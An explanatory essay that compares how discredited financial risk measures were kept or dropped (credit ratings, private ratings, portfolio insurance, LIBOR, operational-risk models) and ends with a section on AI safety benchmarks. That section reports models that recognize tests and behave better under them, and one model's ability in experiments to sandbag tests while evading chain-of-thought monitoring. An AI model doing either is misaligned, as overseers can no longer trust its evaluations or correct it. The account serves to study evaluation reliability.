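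The NAIC justified the change by the poor record of ratings, but Becker and Opp found that the modelled losses were no more accurate. A one-standard-deviation rise in PIMCO's expected loss went with a default rate 9 percentage points higher over the next three years, compared with 26 points for an equal rise in the risk implied by ratings. This comparison favors ratings, because it counts a downgrade to CCC or below as a default, so ratings were partly predicting later ratings. PIMCO's estimates were better at predicting the losses that residential mortgage securities had actually suffered by the end of 2012, and ratings had no significant predictive power for them. Becker and Opp suspect that PIMCO was mostly recording losses that had already begun. On this evidence, neither measure was clearly better.

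The formula made more difference than accuracy did. Modelled losses closely tracked market prices, and insurers had already written most of these securities down to market prices, so subtracting the write-downs from the modelled losses left almost nothing. The NAIC could have kept a capital cushion by using PIMCO's estimates in the old six classes, or removed it by applying the new formula to expected losses derived from ratings.

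Regulators also dropped ratings just after the agencies had become strict. Insurers had accepted generous ratings of mortgage securities for years, and the change came when downgrades were about to cost them billions. This fits the idea that firms keep a risk measure only while it makes them look safe. The largest life insurers gained most, which may reflect their influence. But a regulator trying to prevent a wave of insurance failures would have made the same choice, and the studies can't show which motive was behind it.

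The experiment tests only part of Partnoy's argument. Insurers avoided low-rated mortgage securities because of the capital requirement, and stopped avoiding them when it was removed. But the agencies kept rating new issues, which let Becker and Opp sort insurers' purchases by rating, and other buyers presumably still wanted those ratings. Because the change covered only one kind of buyer and one kind of bond, it could not show whether ratings would survive if no rules used them.

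### Private ratings

Insurers still need ratings for the rest of their bonds, and they have increasingly used private ratings, also called private letter ratings. An agency gives these only to the borrower and the investors in a deal. Insurance regulators convert a private rating into a capital requirement as they would a public one.

The NAIC counted 2,850 privately rated securities at insurers in 2019 and 8,152 in 2023, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. The largest agencies kept issuing about 1,000 of these ratings, so smaller agencies supplied nearly all the growth. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that the share of life insurers' bonds with private ratings rose from about 5% at the end of 2020 to 10.4% at the end of 2024. The Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* reports a later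 figure of 12% from research by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi. At Everlake, an insurer owned by the investment firm Blackstone, the share was 36%.

Gschossmann and colleagues trace part of the growth in privately rated bonds to a rule meant to reduce risk. Until 2021, a life insurer needed capital of 0.39% for both AAA and A− bonds, so it could earn more interest by buying A− bonds without holding more capital. In 2021 the NAIC replaced its six rating classes with twenty, which lowered the requirement to 0.16% for AAA bonds and raised it to 1.02% for A− bonds. Insurers whose existing bonds fared worse under the new scale then bought more privately rated bonds, especially if they were short of capital.

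These bonds were attractive because the private ratings were generous. When a company issued both privately and publicly rated bonds in the same quarter, the capital requirement was on average 1.9 percentage points lower for the privately rated bond. Privately rated bonds also paid about 0.95 percentage points more interest than publicly rated bonds of the same grade. On $100m of bonds, that is $1.9m less capital and about $950,000 more income a year. Gschossmann and colleagues estimate that generous private ratings account for about half of the apparent fall in the riskiness of the affected insurers' portfolios.

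Under the old scale, the capital charge on an investment-grade bond was at most 1.26%, so an average gap of 1.9 points probably comes mostly from companies whose public ratings were below investment grade. But S&P Global (2026) found that 94.7% of the privately rated bonds life insurers bought in one quarter were investment grade. Some of the extra interest may also compensate investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell. The 2021 rule added only about $33bn of demand by the end of 2024, roughly 8% of insurers' privately rated bonds, so most of the growth had other causes.

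KBRA, an agency with a large business in private ratings, made a similar objection to the study by Li, Oh and Ricciardi. According to Private Equity Wire, KBRA said the strongest evidence came from speculative-grade securities, a small part of the market, and called the study's estimate of missing capital "a modelled sensitivity". KBRA has an obvious interest in criticising the study, but its point about speculative grades agrees with the arithmetic above.

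NAIC staff compared 109 securities that they had graded themselves and that later received a private rating. The private ratings were three notches higher on average. The NAIC withdrew its report on the comparison after protests from the industry, according to The Royal Gazette. The comparison is a poor guide to private ratings in general, because insurers would have been much more likely to seek a new rating when they disliked the staff's grade. But it is good evidence that insurers could get a higher rating when they wanted one.

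### The regulators' response

Insurance regulators have tried to control their use of ratings without giving it up. In 2024 they relied on agencies' ratings for more than 152,000 securities. NAIC (2026), the regulators' own proposal for checking the agencies, describes "blind reliance" on the tables that convert each agency's grades into capital classes, because each agency supplies its own table and nobody verifies it.

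Since 2022 insurers have had to file a report explaining the reasons for each private rating. In August 2024 the NAIC gave its analysts the power to challenge a rating. *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) describes the procedure. If an NAIC committee agrees with the analysts that a rating looks unreasonable, insurers that hold the bond have up to 90 days to send information. The analysts then choose their own grade. If it differs from the agency's by at least three notches, a group of state regulators hears both sides and votes on whether to reject the rating. Insurers may replace a rejected rating with another agency's if the bond has one.

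Because the threshold is three notches, an agency's BBB grade for a bond stands even if the NAIC's analysts would have graded it BB+, two notches lower. A life insurer then needs about $1.5m of capital for $100m of these bonds, instead of about $3.2m at BB+. The NAIC expects to use its power to override grades only in "the most egregious circumstances".

The power was due to take effect in January 2026, but KBRA reported a delay. In September the NAIC still cited the power in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had asked whether regulators were keeping up with insurers' private investments (Claims Journal, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*, 2026). The plan for checking the rating agencies themselves is less advanced. The responsible working group sent it back for revision in August 2026, according to the minutes (NAIC 2026). In October, *NAIC proposal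 hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments* (St. Clair 2026) reported that life insurers were resisting a separate proposal to change the capital rules for asset-backed securities.

### License or shared belief

Partnoy concluded in 2017 that the Dodd-Frank reforms had failed. Ratings remained in many rules, institutions kept relying on them mechanically, and the rating agencies were still very profitable. He calls this "regulatory stickiness". This is a problem for his theory, under which reliance should have fallen as the rules were removed. He can reply that too many rules survived, and that reply is fair as long as banks abroad and US insurers need ratings to calculate their capital.

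Mennillo and Sinclair instead think the agencies' authority rests on a shared belief that a rating neutrally measures a risk that exists independently of it. In their view a rating is a judgment that can change the risk it judges, since a government that loses its rating pays more interest and becomes likelier to default. Reforms that aim for better data, more disclosure or more competition still treat ratings as neutral measurements, so they leave the agencies' authority intact. Mennillo and Sinclair note that investors already used ratings widely before the Basel Committee wrote them into its 2004 rules. After a 2006 law opened up official recognition, the number of recognized US agencies rose from three to ten, yet the big three still hold more than 90% of the world market. If agencies sold only a license, the new ones should have taken more business by charging less.

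Mennillo and Sinclair also say that Partnoy would be refuted, at least in theory, if markets kept using ratings after regulators had removed them from every rule. Nobody has run that test. The closest evidence is the growing use of ratings in bond funds' mandates, which counts against Partnoy but does not establish the shared belief. They infer the belief mainly from people's continued use of ratings, but people would also keep using ratings if they had no better common language or simply copied old contracts.

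Private ratings are harder to explain by shared belief. Hardly anyone sees them, so they can't serve as a common language for the market. Investors also demand more interest on privately rated bonds than on publicly rated bonds of the same grade, which they would have less reason to do if they believed the grade. A private rating does reliably lower the buyer's capital requirement, so it is almost purely a license in Partnoy's sense. Small agencies have grown fastest in private ratings, as one would expect if the buyer mainly needs a regulator to accept the grade. The big three still dominate public ratings, where other investors have to respect the grade too. The money market funds also fit Partnoy's account, since far fewer of them mentioned ratings after the SEC changed its rule.

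The two explanations therefore seem to cover different uses of ratings, and the insurance regulators' next step may connect them. Some scholars have reversed Partnoy's argument, saying that official supervision makes the agencies look more trustworthy and so increases reliance on them. Mennillo and Sinclair call this the license hypothesis "reversed", and think that it, like the original, gives governments too much credit for the agencies' authority. The NAIC says it intends its planned checks only to inform its own use of ratings, not to regulate the agencies. But an agency that passed the checks could advertise this, much as the agencies on the SEC's list could after 1975.

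## Measures that were abandoned, and what it took

VaR and credit ratings both stayed in use after public failures, but studying only the measures that survived can't show why they did. Suppose twenty measures fail in public, twelve survive, and nine of those twelve appear in regulations. To tell whether regulation helped them survive, we also need to know how many of the eight abandoned measures appeared in regulations. If six did, the share is 75% in both groups, and regulation made no difference. If only two did, then nine of the eleven regulated measures survived, compared with three of the nine others, and regulation probably mattered.

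Three well-documented cases of abandonment are portfolio insurance, LIBOR, and the models that banks used to set capital for operational risk. Only the models are risk measures in the strict sense. Portfolio insurance was a trading strategy built on a risk model, and LIBOR was an interest-rate benchmark, but people relied on both as they relied on VaR, and both failed in public.

### Portfolio insurance

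Leland O'Brien Rubinstein Associates (LOR), a Los Angeles firm founded in 1981, invented portfolio insurance and sold it for annual fees, mostly to company pension funds. The Los Angeles Times' *Leland O’Brien’s Image Marred in ‘Meltdown’* (1987) reported that about $61bn was under some form of portfolio insurance by the summer of 1987. The $61bn was about 2% of the value of US shares. Fortune's *The Great Crash* (1987) put the total two years earlier at about $15bn.

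A client chose a maximum loss, usually 5% to 10%, and a computer program calculated how much stock to sell as the market fell. Suppose the maximum loss is 5% over a year, volatility is 15% a year and the interest rate is 6%. Under Black–Scholes, the fund should start with about 21% of its shares sold. After a 10% fall in the market, it should have sold a total of about 45%, and after a 20% fall, about 75%. On a day like October 19, 1987, it would have had to sell more than half of its shares in a few hours.

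The market could not absorb such sales. LOR sold futures worth about $250m that day but needed to sell at least three times as many. San Diego Gas & Electric had a floor meant to limit losses on its $350m pension portfolio to 5%, or $17.5m, but it lost between $60m and $70m. O'Brien later acknowledged that LOR's average account had ended 3 to 4 percentage points below its floor, according to Fridson's *Capital Ideas and Market Realities*, a review of a book on the crash. Rubinstein, a founder of LOR, wrote in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* (1988) that most programs had not broken their floors. Both can be true, because a few large misses would pull down the average and Rubinstein was writing about the whole industry.

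Clients left quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *Firm Pioneered Portfolio Insurance* reports that Wells Fargo had $9bn under the strategy before the crash and about $3bn by early 1988. Hayne Leland, another LOR founder, would not give his own firm's figure but called Wells Fargo's experience "not atypical". The figures cover only one firm and Leland was an interested party, but Fridson also writes that the crash "more or less killed" portfolio insurance.

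Wells Fargo's manager gave cost as the main reason. The strategy imitates an option to sell at the floor price, and options become more expensive when prices swing more. In the example above, the option would cost about 1.9% of the portfolio at 15% volatility and about 6.8% at 30%. The manager also mentioned doubts about the strategy's "social acceptability". The Brady task force had just linked portfolio insurers to 20% of the heavy selling around the crash, though Fridson thinks nobody can prove that they caused the crash. Clients did not wait for proof, because they could compare the floor they had been promised with the money they had left. A bank's directors cannot tell from one bad day whether a 99% VaR was wrong.

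Portfolio insurance also became less useful as more people adopted it, whereas a railway gauge becomes more useful. *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* (Jacobs, 1997) describes a model by Gerard Gennotte and Leland in which insured holdings equal to 5% of the market can set off a 30% fall in prices if other traders don't know the sales are coming. If everyone knows, prices fall 1%. A client who left alone therefore didn't lose a useful way to compare results with others, and no longer had to sell in the same rush as other clients. Clients needed nobody's permission to leave, and the sellers of the strategy bore most of the cost.

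Demand for the strategy had come partly from a new accounting rule for pensions. Burr, in *Jacobs Blames Portfolio Insurance*, reports that sellers also promoted the strategy as help with it. The rule did not keep clients from leaving after the crash, which counts against the idea that demand created by rules is enough for a product to survive. But an accounting rule that makes a product attractive supports it less strongly than a capital rule that names it.

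Clients also left before a good replacement existed. Exchanges listed options to sell a share index, but most had short terms, and the SEC limited how many an investor could hold. The American Stock Exchange introduced three-year index options on the morning of the crash. In 1992, LOR launched a fund that could be split into pieces, one of which paid out if the market fell. It raised $1bn instead of the planned $2bn and closed after three years. Large investors increasingly bought custom options from banks.

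The method survived inside the banks that sold those options, so the pension funds that had abandoned it were now paying someone else to carry it out. A dealer who sells protection has to sell shares or futures as the market falls, as LOR's program did. In a discussion published in Derivatives Strategy's *Hall of Fame 2000* (2000), William Brodsky, chairman of the Chicago options exchange, said that hedging by its members generated more than 100m shares of trading a day on the New York Stock Exchange. Jacobs, a critic of portfolio insurance since 1982, thought this hedging posed the same danger, while Brodsky thought options had made the stock market easier to trade in.

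### LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. Each day a panel of banks submitted their rates, and the administrator published averages for several currencies and loan periods. Borrowers and lenders used it to set variable payments, such as the interest on a company's loan.

Panel banks had a reason to cheat because they held contracts tied to the result. A bank due to receive three-month LIBOR on $100bn of derivatives would gain $2.5m a quarter if the rate were 0.01 percentage points higher. After the financial crisis, investigators in several countries found that banks had tried to manipulate the rate. They also found a deeper problem. Banks had almost stopped making the loans to one another that LIBOR was meant to measure, so many submissions rested on judgment.

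In 2014 the Federal Reserve set up the Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC), a group of banks and other firms, to find a replacement for dollar LIBOR. Its closing report, ARRC (2023), estimates that about $200tn of contracts, ten times US GDP, used the dollar rate. *From LIBOR to risk-free rates*, by the loan market's trade body, the LMA, puts the total including other currencies at about $350tn. Most of these contracts were derivatives between financial firms, but mortgages, student loans and credit cards used LIBOR too.

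Regulators first tried to repair LIBOR, as the Basel Committee did with VaR in 2009. They improved its supervision and required banks to base submissions on real transactions where there were any, but there were too few. Some banks began to leave the panels even though officials asked them to stay. Officials began warning in 2013 that this might happen, but most users of LIBOR ignored them.

In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, head of the British regulator responsible for LIBOR, said it had taken a lot of effort to persuade banks to keep contributing to the rate. They had agreed to continue until the end of 2021, and Bailey would not guarantee the rate after that. A month earlier the Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC) had chosen a successor, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which measures the cost of actual overnight loans backed by US government bonds.

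Even then, use of the old rate grew. Contracts tied to dollar LIBOR rose from $199tn at the end of 2016 to $223tn, according to a progress report, ARRC (2021). If firms had stopped signing new ones, more than 80% of the 2016 total would have expired by the end of 2021. As in the adoption example, firms kept signing because a firm loses by switching alone while everyone else uses the old measure. A speech that makes the measure's future doubtful does not change that incentive today, but a definite end date does, because the old measure will be useless after that date and switching is better whatever other firms do.

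In March 2021, regulators announced the end dates for LIBOR, giving the main dollar rates until June 30, 2023. About $90tn of the $223tn in dollar LIBOR exposures, or 40%, was due to run past that date, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ARRC* (2021).

Those contracts were the hardest part, because few of them had workable terms for a permanent end to LIBOR. Many bonds would have frozen at the last published rate. Suppose a company had issued $100m of bonds paying LIBOR plus 1%, LIBOR ended at 0.2%, and market rates then rose to 5%. Investors would have received $1.2m a year instead of $6m. Business loans would typically have switched to a bank's prime rate, which was well above LIBOR. If the prime rate was three percentage points higher, a company with a $100m loan would have paid $3m more a year. In each case one side stood to gain from the bad clause, and changing it often required every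 lender or bondholder to agree.

Two steps got around this. In October 2020 ISDA, the derivatives dealers' association, published a standard amendment that firms could adopt for all their existing derivatives at once. In March 2022 Congress passed an act that substituted a rate based on SOFR in contracts under US law that nobody could practically amend. riskcompliance.biz's *Final Reflections on the LIBOR Transition* (2023) notes that three dollar LIBOR rates would continue until September 2024 in "synthetic" form, calculated without submissions from banks, to allow more time for the remaining contracts.

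The ARRC says the move from dollar LIBOR to SOFR took private firms billions of dollars and millions of hours of work, but it gives no breakdown. It also describes the change as perhaps the most complicated ever made to financial markets, which may be overstated because it was assessing its own project. But dollar LIBOR has ended, and the New York Fed now calls SOFR the dominant benchmark for dollar interest rates.

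There is still demand for rates that resemble LIBOR. Many companies want to know their interest bill at the start of a period, which daily SOFR does not allow. The ARRC therefore accepted a forward-looking version, Term SOFR, but only for business loans and a few related uses. Other firms offered new rates based on banks' unsecured borrowing. In July 2023 the international body of securities regulators found that these rates had weaknesses like LIBOR's. Their administrators had produced auditors' statements that the rates met the body's standards, and LIBOR's administrator had made the same claim for LIBOR.

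### Banks' models for operational risk

Operational risk is the danger of losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events, such as losses caused by a rogue trader or a fine for misleading customers. The Basel Committee's 2004 rules let a bank, with its supervisor's approval, use its own model's estimate as its capital requirement for operational risk (the Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019) restates the rule). The model had to estimate the loss that the bank should exceed in only one year in a thousand, which was in effect a one-year 99.9% VaR.

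Nobody could backtest such a figure, because a correct model should produce only one exception in a thousand years. Even a hundred banks with correct models would together have only one exception every ten years.

The estimates were also unstable. Suppose a bank has 25 losses above $1m in a typical year, and the chance that such a loss is larger than x million dollars is 1/x^a. The once-in-a-thousand-years loss is then roughly $1m × 25,000^(1/a), or about $0.86bn if a is 1.5. The bank has to estimate a from its own history. Ten years of data contain only about 250 losses, so the estimate has a standard error of about 0.1. An estimate of 1.4 gives a requirement of $1.4bn, while 1.6 gives $0.56bn. Two banks with the same risks and methods could therefore report figures that differ by a factor of 2.5 by chance, and in practice their methods differed too.

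The Basel Committee gave variation in results as its main reason for removing banks' operational risk models. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed a single formula for every bank, arguing that complex models with incomparable results had eroded confidence in banks' capital ratios. The Committee confirmed the change in December 2017. Its *Finalising Basel III* (2017) adds that capital requirements had been too small to cover some banks' losses in the financial crisis, and that misconduct fines are hard to predict with a model.

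The new formula takes a percentage of a measure of the bank's income, with a higher percentage for larger banks, and then adjusts the result for the bank's average annual losses over the past ten years. For income of €10bn, the result before adjustment is €1.47bn. Average losses of €98m a year leave it unchanged, and losses twice as high raise it by about 24%. The calculation is crude, but two banks with the same accounts get the same requirement.

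IFLR's *PRIMER* explains that banks had paid for the old models partly because they expected lower capital requirements in return. They lost that investment, and KPMG (2016) expected the new formula to raise requirements at some banks. A commentary on Risk.net, *Discarding the AMA Could Become a Source of OpRisk*, called the proposals "radical and ill-conceived", partly because it expected banks with no model to maintain to watch their risks less closely. But opposition seems to have been less united than it was to the trading rules. *Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling* quotes the Committee's secretary general as saying that views on the models "largely converge".

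Even so, the change was slow. The formula was due in January 2022, but the Committee postponed it to 2023 during the pandemic. South Africa applied it only in July 2025, according to BLSA's *Revised operational risk framework (Basel III)* (2025). The United States has not yet finalized its 2026 proposal, which would drop banks' models for operational and credit risk. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reported that banks would still use their operational-risk models to estimate the extra capital that supervisors can demand above the standard minimum.

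### The five cases side by side

| | Portfolio insurance | LIBOR | Operational-risk models | VaR | Credit ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who used it | Pension funds and other large investors | Banks, companies, investors, households | Banks with supervisors' approval | Banks, funds, supervisors | Investors, banks, insurers, regulators |
| What depended on it | About $60bn of shares | More than $200tn of dollar contracts | One part of a bank's capital requirement | Trading capital, traders' limits, tests of models | Capital requirements, fund mandates, loan agreements |
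| Who bears the cost of change | Mainly the sellers | Everyone with a contract, mostly financial firms | Banks that had built models | Banks, through higher capital requirements | Banks, insurers, and parties to contracts |
| Successor | Better options, mostly later | SOFR, chosen six years before the end | Standard formula | Expected shortfall, proposed in 2012 | Partial substitutes |
| Time taken | Three months for two thirds of Wells Fargo's insured assets | Ten years from the first US warnings | Seven years from proposal to the Committee's start date, longer in some countries | Unfinished after 14 years | Unfinished after 16 years |
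| What remains | Option dealers hedge in the same way | Similar rates, with restrictions | Models for supervisors' extra requirements | Most uses | Most uses |

Several common explanations for why discredited measures survive also apply to measures that were abandoned. LIBOR appeared in far more contracts than VaR does. Regulators had written operational-risk models into capital rules, and banks expected to profit from them. Contracts and rules seem to affect how long abandonment takes and how much it costs more than whether it happens. The existence of a successor doesn't explain which measures survived either, since VaR has had one since 2012 and is still used, and most portfolio insurance clients left without one.

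The type of failure doesn't predict whether a measure will be abandoned either. MacKenzie and Bamford group the portfolio insurance of 1987 with the credit rating models of 2007–08, because in both cases people's use of a model helped make its assumptions false. Investors gave up portfolio insurance but kept using ratings.

A more promising difference is how many separate decisions it takes to end a measure. Each portfolio insurance client could quit on its own without putting itself at a disadvantage. LIBOR depended on a few panel banks that no longer wanted to submit rates, and once regulators stopped pressing them to stay, everyone else had to move. The Basel Committee could withdraw the only official use of operational-risk models with one standard, though each country still had to adopt it. No supplier can end VaR by stopping, because every bank calculates its own. Credit ratings do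 have suppliers, but the agencies are paid to keep issuing them. Removing VaR or ratings from one rule doesn't change the traders' limits, fund mandates and other countries' rules that also use them.

This explanation relies on hindsight. In 2016 a careful observer would probably have called LIBOR entrenched, because $199tn of contracts referenced it and warnings had been ignored for years. Saying afterwards that somebody was in a position to end it is nearly the same as saying that it ended. To use the explanation for prediction, one would have to count in advance the people who must agree to end a measure.

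Five cases can also agree with a theory by luck. If a condition has nothing to do with survival and has a 50% chance of being present in each case, the chance that it perfectly separates the three abandoned measures from the two survivors, in either direction, is 2 in 32. Anyone who tries ten such conditions has a 48% chance of finding at least one that does. And these cases are not a random sample, since a measure that a few firms quietly dropped leaves much less of a record than LIBOR.

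Comparing rules that changed together gives somewhat better evidence. In December 2017 the Basel Committee set January 2022 as the start date for both its operational-risk formula and its replacement for VaR in trading capital. The same banks and governments had to deal with both. The EU put the operational-risk formula into effect in January 2025, leaving out the adjustment for a bank's past losses. It postponed the trading rules to 2027, and the Commission then moved to let banks cancel any increase in requirements. International competition may explain part of the difference, because trading moves between countries more easily than most banking. But the Committee also designed the operational-risk formula to avoid a significant rise in total requirements, whereas the trading rules would raise them sharply.

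## Tests of AI safety benchmarks: what they miss, and whether they are then dropped

AI developers publish safety scores with most new models, usually in a report called a system card. Researchers have found serious faults in the benchmarks behind these scores. It is harder to find a public failure that clearly traces back to a benchmark, like the failures that discredited VaR. Developers have already replaced several benchmarks.

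### Known faults, no clear public failure

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classified 170 of them (81%) as testing only known risks with triggers fixed in advance. A typical example is a list of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Another 33 tested for new versions of known problems, for instance by generating fresh attacks automatically, and only two explored dangers nobody had anticipated.

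For 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result was a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm, so in most of the others a cruel joke and usable instructions for a weapon would each count as one failure. The VaR backtest has the same weakness. In addition, 143 benchmarks tested only a single exchange, although much of the harm from chatbots could build up over a long conversation. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

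These are faults of design, like those the Basel Committee listed for VaR long before the 2008 financial crisis. AI has had no failure as clear-cut as that crisis. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm in users who later died by suicide. Even if courts accept these claims, they would discredit a benchmark only if someone had relied on its score as evidence that such users were safe. In 2024 there was often no published score to rely on. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, checked the publications accompanying 29 leading models and found no reported safety evaluation for 13 of them.

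### From refusal rates to real use

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. Yu and colleagues argue that it is a poor guide to what users will encounter, because some kinds of request are far more common than others. For each category of request, they multiply the share that a model does not refuse by the category's share of real queries. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and query shares from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries.

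The main table in the paper contains a mistake. It gives violence the refusal rate and result that belong to sexual content, and the other way round. The appendix has them the right way round, and redoing the multiplication confirms the appendix:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused queries per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
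| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

All four refusal rates are above 80%, but the highest estimate is about 1,000 times the lowest. Most of that gap comes from demand, since queries about sexual content are 119 times as common as queries about self-harm. The rest comes from the failure rates, which are 19.4% for sexual content and 2.2% for self-harm, a ninefold difference.

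Yu and colleagues write that their adjustment preserves the ranking of models, but it does so only within a single category. On AIR 2024 as a whole, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused 84.4% of requests and Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B refused 70.9%. But the adjusted figures for the four categories in the table add up to about 20,000 unrefused queries per million for Opus and 13,700 for Llama, because Llama refused more of the sexual requests, which are the most common.

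The calculation assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark prompts, and WildChat's users may not be typical. It also leaves out severity, and eleven failures on self-harm could easily matter more than 11,500 on sexual content. But it shows that two models with the same score can present very different risks. In a trial benchmark that Yu and colleagues built, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave substandard answers to teenagers describing suicide attempts 12.5% of the time. The researchers put ChatGPT's share of teenage use at 59% and Claude's at 3%, so equal rates imply about twenty times as many poor answers from ChatGPT.

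They bring in severity with an estimate of what copyright failures could cost a platform with 1,000 daily users:

1. The platform receives about 3.65 million queries a year, and about 1% of them are jailbreak attempts.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of the jailbreak prompts that asked for copyrighted material, which gives about 219 failures.
3. About 0.2% of alleged infringements lead to a lawsuit, which gives 0.44 lawsuits a year.
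4. At a typical award of $31,591, the expected cost is about $14,000 a year, which the researchers round to $10,000.

The typical award is the midpoint of a very wide range on a logarithmic scale. If awards follow a bell curve on that scale, a few are enormous, which raises the average award to about $400,000 and the expected cost to nearly $180,000. A benchmark that reports only the 0.6% leaves out both the range of awards and the expected cost.

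### How benchmarks wear out

A fixed test can also become less reliable with age. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead the people who rely on it, along with 196 remedies. They used the lists to score 26 benchmarks, 13 of which measure safety.

The researchers start by assuming that every failure will happen, then give a benchmark points for each remedy its designers have adopted. One possible failure, which they give a severity of 0.8 out of 1, is that developers can run the test as often as they like and tune their models to it. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, restricts such runs, and the researchers judge that this makes the failure 70% less likely. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points. The researchers then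 convert the total for each of five qualities to a scale from 0 to 100.

Scores for longevity, or how well a benchmark holds up over time, are very low, with a median of 4 for the safety benchmarks and 9 for the others. Six of the safety benchmarks scored zero, including two of the best known. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common falsehoods. Academics usually publish their test questions so that other researchers can repeat the work, and developers can then train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. AILuminate scored 75, partly because it keeps its grading system private, but this means outsiders can't check the grading.

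These scores are expert judgments, and five reviewers who scored BBQ separately agreed only moderately. The research team included people who had worked on AILuminate, which came first overall, but also an author of BBQ, which got zero for longevity. The researchers had only seven benchmarks on which to check whether low longevity scores predict fast wear, and they say that is far too few to support a conclusion.

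Faulty grading can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.5's low score on hateful content and traced it to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

### Scores that rise with general ability

A safety score can improve because a model has become more capable overall. *Safetywashing* (2024) combined models' results on general tests into a single capability score and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The correlation was strong for truthfulness and resistance to fixed attacks, and much weaker for social bias and resistance to adaptive attacks. More capable models tended to do worse on tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and of how much they could help someone build weapons.

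If the correlation between a safety benchmark and capability is 0.8, capability accounts for 64% of the variation in safety scores. A developer could then report higher safety scores each year without doing any safety work. These scores may still be accurate, since a model that knows more probably repeats fewer falsehoods. But they aren't evidence that the developer's safety work succeeded, and a more capable model can do more damage when it fails.

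Results from 2026 suggest that the link between capability and safety scores depends on how a test is scored. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes a factual test that deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Hallucination rates, which measure how often a model makes things up, ranged from 22% to 94% across 26 models. The rate was 26% for the small Claude 4.5 Haiku and 89% for the far more capable GPT-5.4. Newer models don't always improve on refusals either. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

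### Models that recognize a test

Banks that were short of capital seem to have distorted their VaR figures, but the portfolios could not react to being measured. By contrast, an AI model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 60% of tests, its measured failure rate is 2%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognizes 90% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, although real users see no change.

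OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" as a limitation of the tests that check whether Astra respects the limits set for it, and adds that finding no failures in such tests does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. OpenAI looks for evaluation awareness by searching the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs that it is considering how it will be graded. This search finds only what the model writes down, and Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information there. In experiments that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected.

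OpenAI designed those experiments to provoke evasion, so they are evidence of what Astra can do, not of what it usually does. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Tests made from real work should be harder for a model to recognize as tests, so this simulation is better evidence than invented scenarios, though OpenAI was still measuring its own product.

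### What developers kept and what they dropped

Röttger and colleagues checked the publications for 29 leading models in July 2024 and found results on only 14 public safety datasets, six of which appeared just once. TruthfulQA appeared eight times and BBQ six times. The five most popular datasets dated from 2020 or 2022, although 102 of the 144 datasets in their review came out in 2023 or 2024. Two of the five asked models to complete a piece of text, a format that suits older systems better than chatbots. Developers often presented TruthfulQA as a test of capability, which fits the finding in *Safetywashing* that truthfulness scores mostly follow capability.

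The second count, by Stanford HAI, covers seven leading models from 2025. Almost all the developers reported results on the same capability tests, but most entries in the table of safety tests are empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two safety tests. TruthfulQA is not on Stanford's list and may have fallen out of use, though Stanford chose which tests to include.

Neither count follows one developer from model to model. Companies also do much of their testing in private. Of the 16 releases in the 2024 count that did report safety results, 11 used undisclosed data. Recent system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic provide a partial record of what happened to particular tests:

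| Test | Ceiling or known fault | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's standard test of disallowed content | Near-perfect scores by August 2025 | OpenAI announced its retirement and moved to a harder set, which it still used in September 2026 |
| StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test | 99.5% to 99.9% for GPT-5's reasoning model in August 2025 | OpenAI reported it again for GPT-5.2, then built a new jailbreak set for Astra |
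| Two OpenAI tests of prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads) | Recent models had reached the ceiling | OpenAI had dropped both by September 2026 |
| BBQ | Public questions from 2021; zero for longevity | OpenAI reported it in August 2025 and Anthropic in June 2026 |

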